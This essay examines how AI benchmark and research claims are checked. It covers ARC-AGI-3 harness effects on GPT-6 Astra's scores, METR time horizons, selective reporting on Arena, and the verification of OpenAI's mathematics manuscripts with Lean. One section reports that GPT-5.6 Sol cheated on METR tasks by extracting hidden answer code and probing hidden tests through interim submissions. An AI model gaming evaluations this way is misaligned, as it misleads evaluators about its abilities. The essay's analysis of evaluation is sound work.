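A test score should be easy to check, because the tasks and the scoring rule exist before the company makes its claim. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it said in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games, with a score of 99.9%. A model saturates a benchmark when it scores so close to the maximum that the benchmark can no longer distinguish it from a better model. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that owns the games, had run the model itself and published its results the same day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which reports that Astra scored 99.9% in one harness and 62.7% in another. Both scores are accurate, but the harnesses differed in how much they let the model remember.

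### What the games measure

ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games on a grid, without instructions. The player has to find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. Before launch, ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by those who finished it. A model's score depends on how many actions it takes compared with that baseline, so it earns less for a level it completes with many wasted actions.

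ARC Prize says that people can solve all the games, but they lose marks, as Astra does, for taking more moves than the baseline. A person can therefore solve every game and still score below 100%. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. If that holds for the hidden games too, Astra's 62.7% was above the average tester's score, even in the harness that suited it less.

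ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that two earlier models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7, scored only 0.43% and 0.18%.

### What each harness let the model remember

ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. Between moves, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. In July 2026, OpenAI described how this had affected GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. The harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, leaving a record of past moves and some brief notes but none of the plans behind them, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

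The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features a company has built for its own models. For Astra, it keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, and it summarises a long conversation (which OpenAI calls compaction) instead of cutting off the start. OpenAI uses both features in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool, and sells them to other developers.

ARC Prize ran Astra in both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. The table gives each run's score and cost on the hidden games, with costs rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

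| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

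Memory affected the score far more than reasoning effort did. With the adapter and no reasoning, Astra scored 34 points more than it did at maximum effort in the Standard harness. It also cost less, presumably because it did not have to rediscover the rules on every turn. Oddly, in the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with a little. Perhaps a model that cannot reason privately does more of its thinking in the notes, which the harness preserves. The difference may also be chance, since ARC Prize does not average over repeated runs.

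The two headline scores come from different rows. At maximum effort, the model scored 62.7% in one harness and 98.6% with the adapter. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reported that the draft OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch also gave 98.6%. The published announcement used a higher figure, with a disclaimer that scores are the maximum at any effort.

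### Which score readers can compare

Only the Standard harness allows a comparison between companies, because it treats every model alike. It still puts a model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning at a greater disadvantage than one that has learned to keep good notes. The 62.7% therefore measures both Astra's ability to learn a game and its ability to cope with a restriction that its customers need not impose.

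The 99.9% measures Astra together with OpenAI's memory software. This is the more useful figure for a customer who will use the two together. It is arguably also the fairer comparison with people, since ARC Prize's human testers could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. It is misleading when someone presents it as the model's score alone, or compares it with a rival's score from the Standard harness.

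Many news reports made that mistake. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how Astra's 99.9% spread alongside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW admitted that its own launch coverage had made the same comparison. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still a very large improvement over Sol's 7.8%.

A similar confusion had arisen in July. OpenAI reported that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% in the official harness to 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3% with the 30.2% scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. But the Opus 5 figure was ARC Prize's official score, which comes from hidden games and the Standard harness, so the two models were tested on different games under different conditions.

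François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, responded to OpenAI's July results with a rule about harnesses, The Decoder reports. He ruled out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but accepted general-purpose settings available to every customer. He admitted that letting each company use its own settings creates "a potential parity issue", but thought this tolerable if testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score, with labels.

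Even with the rule, the adapter score is hard to interpret. The blogger Simon Willison noted at Astra's launch that Anthropic's Fable 5 had no published score on the benchmark, so there was nothing to compare Astra's with. TNW also reports that Nvidia, the chip maker, built a harness in which Opus 5 cleared every level. If an older model can do that with the right software around it, a near-perfect score does not show that Astra is the better player.

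OpenAI's word "saturates" fits the adapter results, but Astra could still gain 37 points in the Standard harness. ARC Prize also declined to call Astra an artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much human work lacks.

### How ARC Prize verifies a score

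When ARC Prize introduced its verification scheme, it explained that self-reported scores were not comparable because companies choose different questions and prompts. It also wanted to test models on questions they could not have seen. Results on an earlier version of the benchmark had shown why this was needed. According to ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*, a program that had won a 2020 competition solved 39% of the public tasks but only 17% of the hidden ones. A program by Ryan Greenblatt did only slightly better on the public tasks, at 42%, but solved 43% of the hidden ones. The hidden tasks in that version were somewhat harder, and ARC Prize allows for a gap of ten points, but the older program's gap was 22.

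The foundation sorts its tasks by who may see them. Anyone can download the public tasks and practise or train on them. ARC Prize uses the semi-private tasks to test commercial models and restricts the private tasks to a few trusted parties and a competition. In the previous version, ARC-AGI-2, the semi-private and private sets each had 120 tasks, according to ARC Prize.

The foundation's staff run the tests themselves. Under its ARC Prize Verified policy, they write a configuration file that names the model, its reasoning effort and its limits, run the test with open-source software, and publish the results. For ARC-AGI-3, they also publish replays so anyone can watch a run move by move. By default, the model cannot search the web or run code.

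But a commercial model runs on its maker's servers, so ARC Prize has to send the semi-private tasks there. It requires the company to promise not to retain any of the data, and concedes that some could still leak over time. A leak could be serious with these games because the server receives every screen and sends back every move, so a stored record of a winning game would show the next model how to win. ARC Prize cannot inspect the servers, and in the Provider Adapter harness it cannot read the reasoning that the company's system carries forward.

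ARC Prize never gives its private tasks to anyone it does not trust, so it cannot test Astra on them. It cannot use its most secure questions to check the most capable models unless companies agree to run those models on machines that ARC Prize controls.

ARC Prize's main protection against leaks is to release a new version of the benchmark about once a year. It also compares scores on public and semi-private tasks, since an unexpected change in the gap can be a sign that tasks have leaked. This comparison worked better for ARC-AGI-2, where the sets were closely matched and ARC Prize accepts a difference of only three points, compared with fifteen for ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize also expects models to do better on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games, because the public ones are harder, yet Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games and 13.3% on the public ones. With such a wide accepted difference, a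 leak worth several points could easily go unnoticed.

Cost and the number of attempts also affect the result. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 76% on the first version of the benchmark at an estimated $200 per task, and 88% at about $20,000. The budget a tester sets therefore partly determines the score. ARC Prize's policy caps each semi-private run at $10,000, but all twelve Astra runs cost more, and the foundation's post on the results does not explain why. The policy also provides for a single run at each setting, so readers cannot tell how much the score would vary if ARC Prize repeated the test.

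Some of ARC Prize's donors are AI companies. The foundation names its donors, denies them access to the hidden tasks, and says no sponsor can delay or alter a result. Staff with a personal interest in a company must stay out of decisions about it. ARC Prize promises to publish an unreleased model's results within 30 days of the model's release, so a company cannot hide a bad score for a model it has released. However, the policy sets no deadline for models that are never released. If a company had several candidates tested and released only the best, the public might see only one of the scores. ARC Prize says its tests are not a development tool, which should discourage this.

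### When the model cheats

A scoring rule can change a result as much as a harness can. In June 2026, METR estimated the "time horizon" of GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours, or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the runs in which the model had cheated (METR, 2026).

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the measure. METR has over a hundred tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and it pays human experts to do most of them while it records how long they take. A model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a human needs, and the 50% time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. A model with a horizon of 11.3 hours is therefore predicted to have a 50% chance of completing a task that would take an expert 11.3 hours, though the model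 may finish much sooner.

METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden method. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. On another, it used its interim submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated in the same harness.

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take an expert 16 hours. It solves four honestly, cheats on four and fails two. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 40% and the 50% horizon is below 16 hours. If the tester discards the cheating runs, the rate is four out of six, or 67%, and the horizon is above 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 80% and the horizon is longer still. METR has few very long tasks, so its decisions about how to count a few cheating runs can change its estimate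 a lot.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave the estimate of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40. This may understate Sol's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to complete it without cheating. Discarding the cheating runs gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400, and left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it did not do. METR also considers any value above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

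METR published all three values and endorsed none. It concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, and based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The outside evaluation therefore relied partly on the company's own numbers, and OpenAI had a right to review METR's post.

### The best of ten

A company can also mislead readers by reporting one score accurately and leaving out the others. Suppose it has ten variants of a model, all with a true score of 50 on some benchmark. A test contains only a sample of possible questions, so the measured score varies by luck. In this example, the standard error, the typical size of that variation, is 2 points, about right for a test of 625 independent questions. The company tests all ten variants and announces the best result.

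If the luck follows a normal distribution, the largest of ten independent draws lies on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean. The expected best score is then

50 + 1.54 × 2 ≈ 53.1

None of the ten is better than 50. With 27 variants, the expected best score rises to about 54. Retesting the winner on fresh questions would bring its expected score back to 50, so a checker who knows about this kind of inflation can easily remove it.

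The calculation assumes that each variant has its own luck, which is rarely true. Variants of one model tend to get the same questions right, so an easy test flatters them all. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, work out how this limits the gain. If ρ is the correlation between the variants' scores, only the unshared part of the luck helps the best one pull ahead, and the expected best becomes

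50 + 1.54 × 2 × √(1 − ρ)

In one family of models, Yang and Chen put the correlation at 0.46 when they imagined drawing new questions from the same subjects, which makes the expected best of ten 52.3. When they imagined drawing new subjects for one of the two tests, the correlation was 0.92 and the expected best of ten was 50.9. An outsider usually knows neither the correlation nor the number of variants, so Yang and Chen calculate how many hidden variants there could be at each assumed correlation before a published lead would no longer hold. Their method does not cover a company that uses its test results to design the next variant, as developers often do.

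They also examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. In 391 of the pairs, the higher model's lead was too small to be statistically meaningful, even assuming no selection.

### Chatbot Arena and its critics

The best-known dispute over selective reporting concerns Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. Visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each competitor's strength from its wins and losses, much like chess ratings.

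*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies could test many variants on the site in private and publish only the one they chose. Meta tested 27 variants there shortly before it released Llama 4. To see how much luck was involved, the researchers secretly entered the same model twice. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which makes competing models, and they disclosed this. The paper later appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

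Arena denied giving anyone preferential treatment and argued that selection bias disappears quickly as new votes come in. It promised to state that all companies may test several variants before release. If a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, Arena would mark the released model's score "provisional" until it had 2,000 fresh votes. Arena had also stressed that it publishes scores only for models that companies release. Willison found that disappointing, because the researchers had criticised the practice of choosing which of many variants to release.

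The two sides also disagreed about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper gives the gain as about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a rebuttal that appears to come from the arena, put the effect at a tenth of the claimed size. It also objected that the simulated gain depended entirely on how much variation the researchers had assumed.

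That objection is sound, and by the formula above, the effect of selection depends on the margin of error. The identical copies had margins of about 20 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 10. With errors that large, chance can easily produce a gap of 17 points between them, and picking the best of 27 equal variants would add about 20 points if their errors were independent. Once a model has tens of thousands of votes, its margin falls to about 3 points, and the same selection would add only about 3. The critics are therefore right about the days after a launch, when a high ranking is worth most to the company, though the arena is right about models that have been on the site for a long time.

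A few points can make a large difference to a model's rank. In the week to 18 October 2026, the top ten models scored between 1,494 and 1,525, according to IT之家's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026). Another 17 points would have lifted the tenth model to second place. On the scale used for chess ratings, a 17-point lead corresponds to winning about 52% of contests.

Fresh votes cannot remove a variant's advantage if the site's visitors really do prefer it, perhaps because it is chattier. Singh and colleagues also found that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the arena's data, and that training on such data raised a model's win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9% but had limited benefit on other tasks. They asked the arena to publish every private score and to cap the number of variants, for example at three. Publishing every score seems the better remedy, because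 readers could then judge how much selection had occurred. The arena has since started a public log of changes to its methods, according to the September 2025 policy of LMArena, as it was then called.

### Who checks the test

The companies under test often find a benchmark's faults first. OpenAI worked out how ARC Prize's harness was holding back its models, and The Decoder read Chollet's response as a concession that the official score had put OpenAI at a disadvantage. OpenAI had the expertise to find the problem and a strong reason to look for it, but it has no such reason to look for errors that raise its scores. A checker that relied on complaints from companies would therefore tend to correct its results upwards, unless rivals could examine the same evidence.

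Some evaluators find their own mistakes. In March 2026 METR corrected a curve-fitting error that had affected its published time horizons, and recorded the change in a dated log. It publishes its analysis code and raw data, which lets outsiders look for errors too. Three outside academics review ARC Prize's methods, but not its individual results. TNW noticed that Chollet had given Astra's Standard score as 66% in a post, while the foundation's table had 62.7%. The slip was small, but it shows the value of having one authoritative record.

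A benchmark's owner may also have ties to a company that it tests. FrontierMath is a collection of unpublished mathematics problems curated by the research organisation Epoch AI. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had scored just over 25% on it, whereas models such as GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had scored less than 2%. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark's development and had apparently told Epoch not to disclose this until the day it unveiled o3. An Epoch contractor complained publicly that contributing mathematicians had not known about the funding. The funding does not prove that the score was wrong, but a reader in December could not have considered whether it gave OpenAI an advantage. A promise of "new and unpublished" problems also offers less assurance if the company being tested has seen them. ARC Prize names its donors, so readers can take its funding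 into account, but it still depends on those donors.

Even a sound benchmark gives little protection if the company can rewrite its summary of the results. Forlini compared archived copies of OpenAI's Astra announcement and found that several figures had changed within hours. Astra's score on the hardest FrontierMath problems stayed at 97.6%, but the score listed for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78%, which doubled Astra's apparent lead in one afternoon. The Fable score later rose to 83%. Some other edits favoured Anthropic. OpenAI said it had made fixes to give its best estimates, and that most evaluations vary by a few points depending on the model version, harness and run.

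That explanation is plausible, and Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, which works on evaluation, told Forlini that scores often shift just before a launch. He wanted companies to state what had changed in the test whenever they revised a score, which would take little effort.

It would not help with tests that a company keeps to itself. OpenAI's announcement also gave Astra's hallucination rate, meaning how often it states falsehoods as fact, on an internal benchmark. The figure went from 4.2% to 2% and back again. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, pointed out to Forlini that Astra's system card did not give the number of questions. Without that number, a reader cannot tell whether a change of two points is large or trivial. To check the benchmark properly, outsiders would have to read the questions and regrade some of the answers. Hidden benchmarks such as ARC-AGI-3 need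 the same review, but every additional reader makes it harder to keep the questions secret.

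## Checking a claimed discovery: OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

Unlike ARC Prize's hidden games, a mathematical proof doesn't need to be kept secret. A company can publish every line of a claimed proof, but very few people can follow it. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the best-known open questions in mathematics. Four weeks later it published 722 manuscripts by the same model. Mathematicians are still working out which results are correct, which are new, and how much help the model had.

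### What OpenAI published

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years nobody knew whether the speed of a smooth flow could grow without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for an answer. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a vortex that spirals inward and lengthens, speeding up without limit while its energy stays finite. OpenAI published the argument both as a paper and in a form that a computer can check.

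The official problem has four versions, and proving any one of them settles it. Versions A and B state that a fluid with no outside force on it always flows smoothly. Versions C and D state that smooth flow can break down under a smooth outside force. OpenAI claims to have proved C and D. A correct proof would meet the terms of the prize, which OpenAI says it does not intend to claim, but would leave open whether smooth flow can break down without an outside force. The Clay Institute called the problem "apparently" solved and said that the proof still needed checking, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*.

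The October release covered most areas of mathematics. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI sorted the 722 manuscripts into 372 families, each of which may contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. About 42% of the main results (roughly 156) came with a complete proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics.

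OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and warned that some results without a Lean proof might have flaws, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that a company representative said OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification.

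OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated an argument in one and a construction on which the other two depended. OpenAI also revised 14 more to fix proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. Fakti.bg reports that OpenAI credited an internal audit with finding the problems, whereas Infobae writes that experts had detected the error behind the withdrawals. OpenAI's own checks deserve less trust if outsiders found the error first.

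Specialists who have looked at some of the manuscripts disagree about their quality. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most to be correct or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the texts as AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the papers he looked at cited other people's work better. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee of Monash University describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems but could not understand it, and had neither confirmed nor refuted the result.

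### How Lean checks a proof

To use Lean, someone first writes the theorem as a formal statement in which every term has an exact definition. A person or an AI system then writes the proof, often as a series of short commands, which Lean expands into a complete chain of elementary steps. A small program called the kernel accepts the chain only if every step follows from the definitions, from results already proved, or from a few basic axioms. Nobody has to trust the author, because the kernel rejects a bad step whoever wrote it. A checker should also check that the author has not added convenient axioms or used "sorry", a placeholder command that makes Lean accept a gap in the proof.

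The kernel does not compare the formal statement with the claim in English. Suppose someone claims that there is a real number x for which 1/x = 0. This is false in ordinary mathematics, because 1 divided by a number is never zero and 1/0 has no value. But Lean's library assigns a value to every division, and when the divisor is zero, that value is zero. The convention saves people from having to prove again and again that a divisor is not zero. It also means that Lean accepts this theorem:

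`theorem claim : ∃ x : ℝ, 1 / x = 0 := ⟨0, by simp⟩`

The part before ":=" is the formal statement, "there is a real number x such that 1/x = 0". The part after it is the proof, which sets x to 0 and tells Lean to simplify 1/0 to 0. The proof is correct, but it proves a fact about Lean's version of division, not the original claim. Adding the condition that x is not zero would repair the statement and make it impossible to prove.

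A slip like this is easy to spot in one line about numbers, but in a theorem about fluids it could lie in the definition of a smooth force or of finite energy, where only a specialist would notice it. Lean still saves the specialist a great deal of work, because confirming that OpenAI has proved version C requires a close reading of the formal statement and its definitions, but not following an argument of more than 120 pages. Four days after the October release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that its formal statements matched the original problems.

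### When the paper and the Lean proof differ

A correct Lean proof of the right theorem can also accompany a faulty paper. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to translate a faulty proof of a true statement into Lean. The statement was that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 when x is 0, whereas the original expression equals 1. Astra instead used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof. Anyone who knew only that Lean had accepted the result might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

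This happens because the AI system revises its Lean proof until the kernel accepts it, and the kernel does not check whether the proof still follows the paper. If the paper contains an error, the system has to depart from the paper to produce a proof the kernel accepts.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in the Navier–Stokes work. One lemma in OpenAI's paper bounds a function using four more derivatives of the input than of the output. The closest Lean theorem uses five, so it is weaker because it assumes more. Elsewhere, the Lean proof reaches a different bound by a different method. The researchers used Astra to look for mismatches and then checked them by hand, which they describe as very time-consuming.

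They do not claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The theorem therefore looks much more secure than the paper. That is enough for someone who wants to know whether the equations can break down, but not for a mathematician who wants to reuse the four-derivative bound, which the Lean proof does not establish.

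Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no computer program could resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, and that doing so is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. This rules out a perfect general translator, but we can infer little from it about how hard any particular paper is to translate, and they themselves showed that patient readers can compare the two versions.

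### Proofs that only people can check

More than half of the main results in the October release had no Lean proof, so checking them depends entirely on human readers. The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, shows how the choice of readers affects the trust a result deserves. OpenAI announced on 19 July 2025 that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems and earned 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) reported at the time that former medallists had graded the answers for the company and that nobody had independently confirmed the marks. *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement* (Edwards, 2025) points out that the organisers had asked AI companies to wait until 28 July to announce their results.

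Google submitted its model's answers to the Olympiad's markers, who awarded the same score. Their marking is stronger evidence because they had no stake in the result and applied the official marking scheme. But OpenAI published its full solutions, and Olympiad solutions are short enough for many mathematicians to mark, so official marking mattered less than it would for a manuscript that only a few people could assess.

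Research problems can also come with people prepared to mark the answers. First Proof, a challenge from February 2026, set AI systems ten research-level problems that leading experts had already solved. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. But each problem came with someone who knew a solution, and the number of problems was fixed in advance, which made failures hard to hide. Neither safeguard is available when a company chooses its own open problems and nobody else has solved them.

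### Whether the result is new

A correct proof may repeat published work. In October 2025 the OpenAI manager Kevin Weil wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and had made progress on eleven more. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, quickly corrected him. "Open" on the site means that Bloom does not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found papers that he had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. Bloom caught the mistake because he knew what "open" meant on his site, but Lean could not have caught it, because it checks only whether a proof is correct.

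Bloom could settle the matter quickly because whole solutions were already in print, but partial borrowing is harder to judge. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results, each with a Lean proof, and said that there had been no progress on the main result of each problem for at least a decade. Scientific American reported that experts who read the paper found that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent research without properly citing them. The theorems could still be new, but OpenAI was wrong to claim that nobody had made progress.

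The dispute over Navier–Stokes concerns both private and published work. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, had been developing an approach begun by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. According to Scientific American, by 15 August 2026 they had shown that the Euler equations, a simpler version of Navier–Stokes without friction, can break down, and had verified the proof in Lean. Their result involved an outside force. OpenAI's agents later found a breakdown in the Euler equations without one, then went on to Navier–Stokes.

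OpenAI says it began work on 1 September after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. Buckmaster and Alpöge alleged that the company had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this and says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw their work before it was public. It acknowledges that their result on the Euler equations with a force came first. It also says that anonymised data from their use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it cannot rule this out.

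Outsiders can check parts of this dispute. Dated files could show who proved what first, and specialists can compare the arguments. OpenAI says it offered to show the two mathematicians its prompts, which could reveal whether staff had passed on anyone's ideas. But only OpenAI can say who opened a customer's conversations and what went into the training data, and a checker would need its internal logs to test that answer. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises the wider question of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished discoveries. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted by Willison, fears that researchers will stop sharing promising ideas, since even a rumour can now set off a huge AI effort on the same problem.

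A similar dispute arose in biology the same month. Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, and a Copenhagen group said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude, as *The New York Times* reported. Laboratory tests of the enzymes could not settle who had found what. A checker would have to compare the group's dated records and its conversations with Claude against what Claude later proposed.

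### How much people contributed

OpenAI says its staff did a good deal to direct the agents' work on Navier–Stokes. They gave different versions of the problem to separate groups of agents. After the Euler result, they moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They later used Codex to collect the best ideas from each group and passed these on to the others. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once and reached its proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. The agents may still have done all the mathematics themselves, but people decided which problem got the computing power and which ideas to share between groups.

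For the October manuscripts, OpenAI claims much less human involvement. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI told *Scientific American* it had produced nearly every paper by giving one prompt to one agent. Sutherland advises readers to treat that claim as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and other people can repeat the results. A Lean proof can't verify the claim, because it would look the same whether the model had worked alone or a professor had supplied the main idea. Exceptions to the standard procedure include a result on the Riemann zeta function, whose write-up OpenAI had people edit for readability.

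The prompts would be the most useful evidence, but OpenAI published them for only ten of the results, along with summaries of the model's reasoning. Even a complete prompt doesn't show how the company chose the problem. Some of the questions were very specialised or ran against expert opinion. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of these, and suggested that the model itself was posing them. Infobae reports that OpenAI did not answer *Scientific American*'s question about this. If the model chose some of its own questions, it may have done more of the research than OpenAI has claimed, and it may have picked questions it was likely to be able to answer.

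The Olympiad results raised the same issue on a smaller scale. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* quotes Google as saying that it gave its model good solutions to earlier problems and some general advice on approaching Olympiad questions. This seems fair, since human contestants also prepare with old problems and advice, and Google's disclosure let readers judge for themselves.

### The attempts that failed

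When OpenAI published its ten results in August, it said it had spent less than $2,000 on each. Willison (2026) noticed that it had not said how many other problems it had spent the same amount on without success. In October, OpenAI said the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so the 372 families represent a success rate of about 9%, counting partial solutions as successes. Leech and colleagues call this "insanely impressive" but point out that an earlier OpenAI announcement had given a rate of 45%.

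The number of failures also affects how much readers should trust the successes. Suppose a model solves 300 of 4,000 problems correctly and writes a wrong proof for each of the other 3,700. Suppose also that the company's own check passes every correct proof and catches 98% of the wrong ones. The check misses 74 wrong proofs, so the company publishes 374 results, about 20% of which are wrong. If the model had solved 300 of only 400 problems, the same check would have missed two wrong proofs, less than 1% of the published results.

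In practice, a model may give up on a problem instead of writing a wrong proof, and Lean would stop all 74 from passing as verified. The risk is greatest for the results without Lean proofs, which is why the size of the set they came from is so important.

Sutherland wants OpenAI to say which problems its model failed to solve, as well as how many. Other mathematicians could then see whether the model fails in particular fields or on particular kinds of argument. They could also try the same problems with other models, which would be closer to a fair test than a list of successes.

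### When manuscripts arrive by the hundred

Mathematicians usually trust a proof once other specialists have read it, and journals ask a few specialists to do this as unpaid referees. About 216 of the 372 families had no Lean proof when OpenAI released them. If each needed two referees for two weeks, checking them all would take 864 weeks of work, or about 18 years for one person working full-time. The real figure could be several times higher or lower, and no single person could check them all because the manuscripts cover so many fields. The average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service. At that rate, OpenAI could produce a second batch long before anyone had finished reading the first.

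The Association for Human Mathematics called the release a demonstration of power rather than scholarship, and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. A boycott would probably leave more of the manuscripts unread. Michael Douglas of Harvard University, by contrast, said the release marked the start of a new era. Whichever view is right, someone has to decide which manuscripts to check first.

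A single sign error led to the withdrawal of three manuscripts because two depended on the third, so referees should begin with the results on which others rely. If a result has a Lean proof, they can check the formal statement first and leave the prose until someone wants to reuse the method. Narrow results that nobody needs can wait. OpenAI records corrections as new versions and keeps the old ones public, which helps, but a revision history does not show whether experts have approved a manuscript or nobody has opened it. A register of who has read which parts would be more useful than a count of withdrawals.

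OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it drew on recommendations for the release from an advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study, a research centre in Princeton. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that OpenAI set up the group, which had urged AI companies to publish results promptly, disclose the model, prompts and computing power used, and avoid turning discoveries into marketing. The group stressed that taking part did not amount to validating the results, but Engadget reported that the group had confirmed them. A shared verification body would need to label its advice very clearly so that people don't mistake it for confirmation of claims the body never checked.

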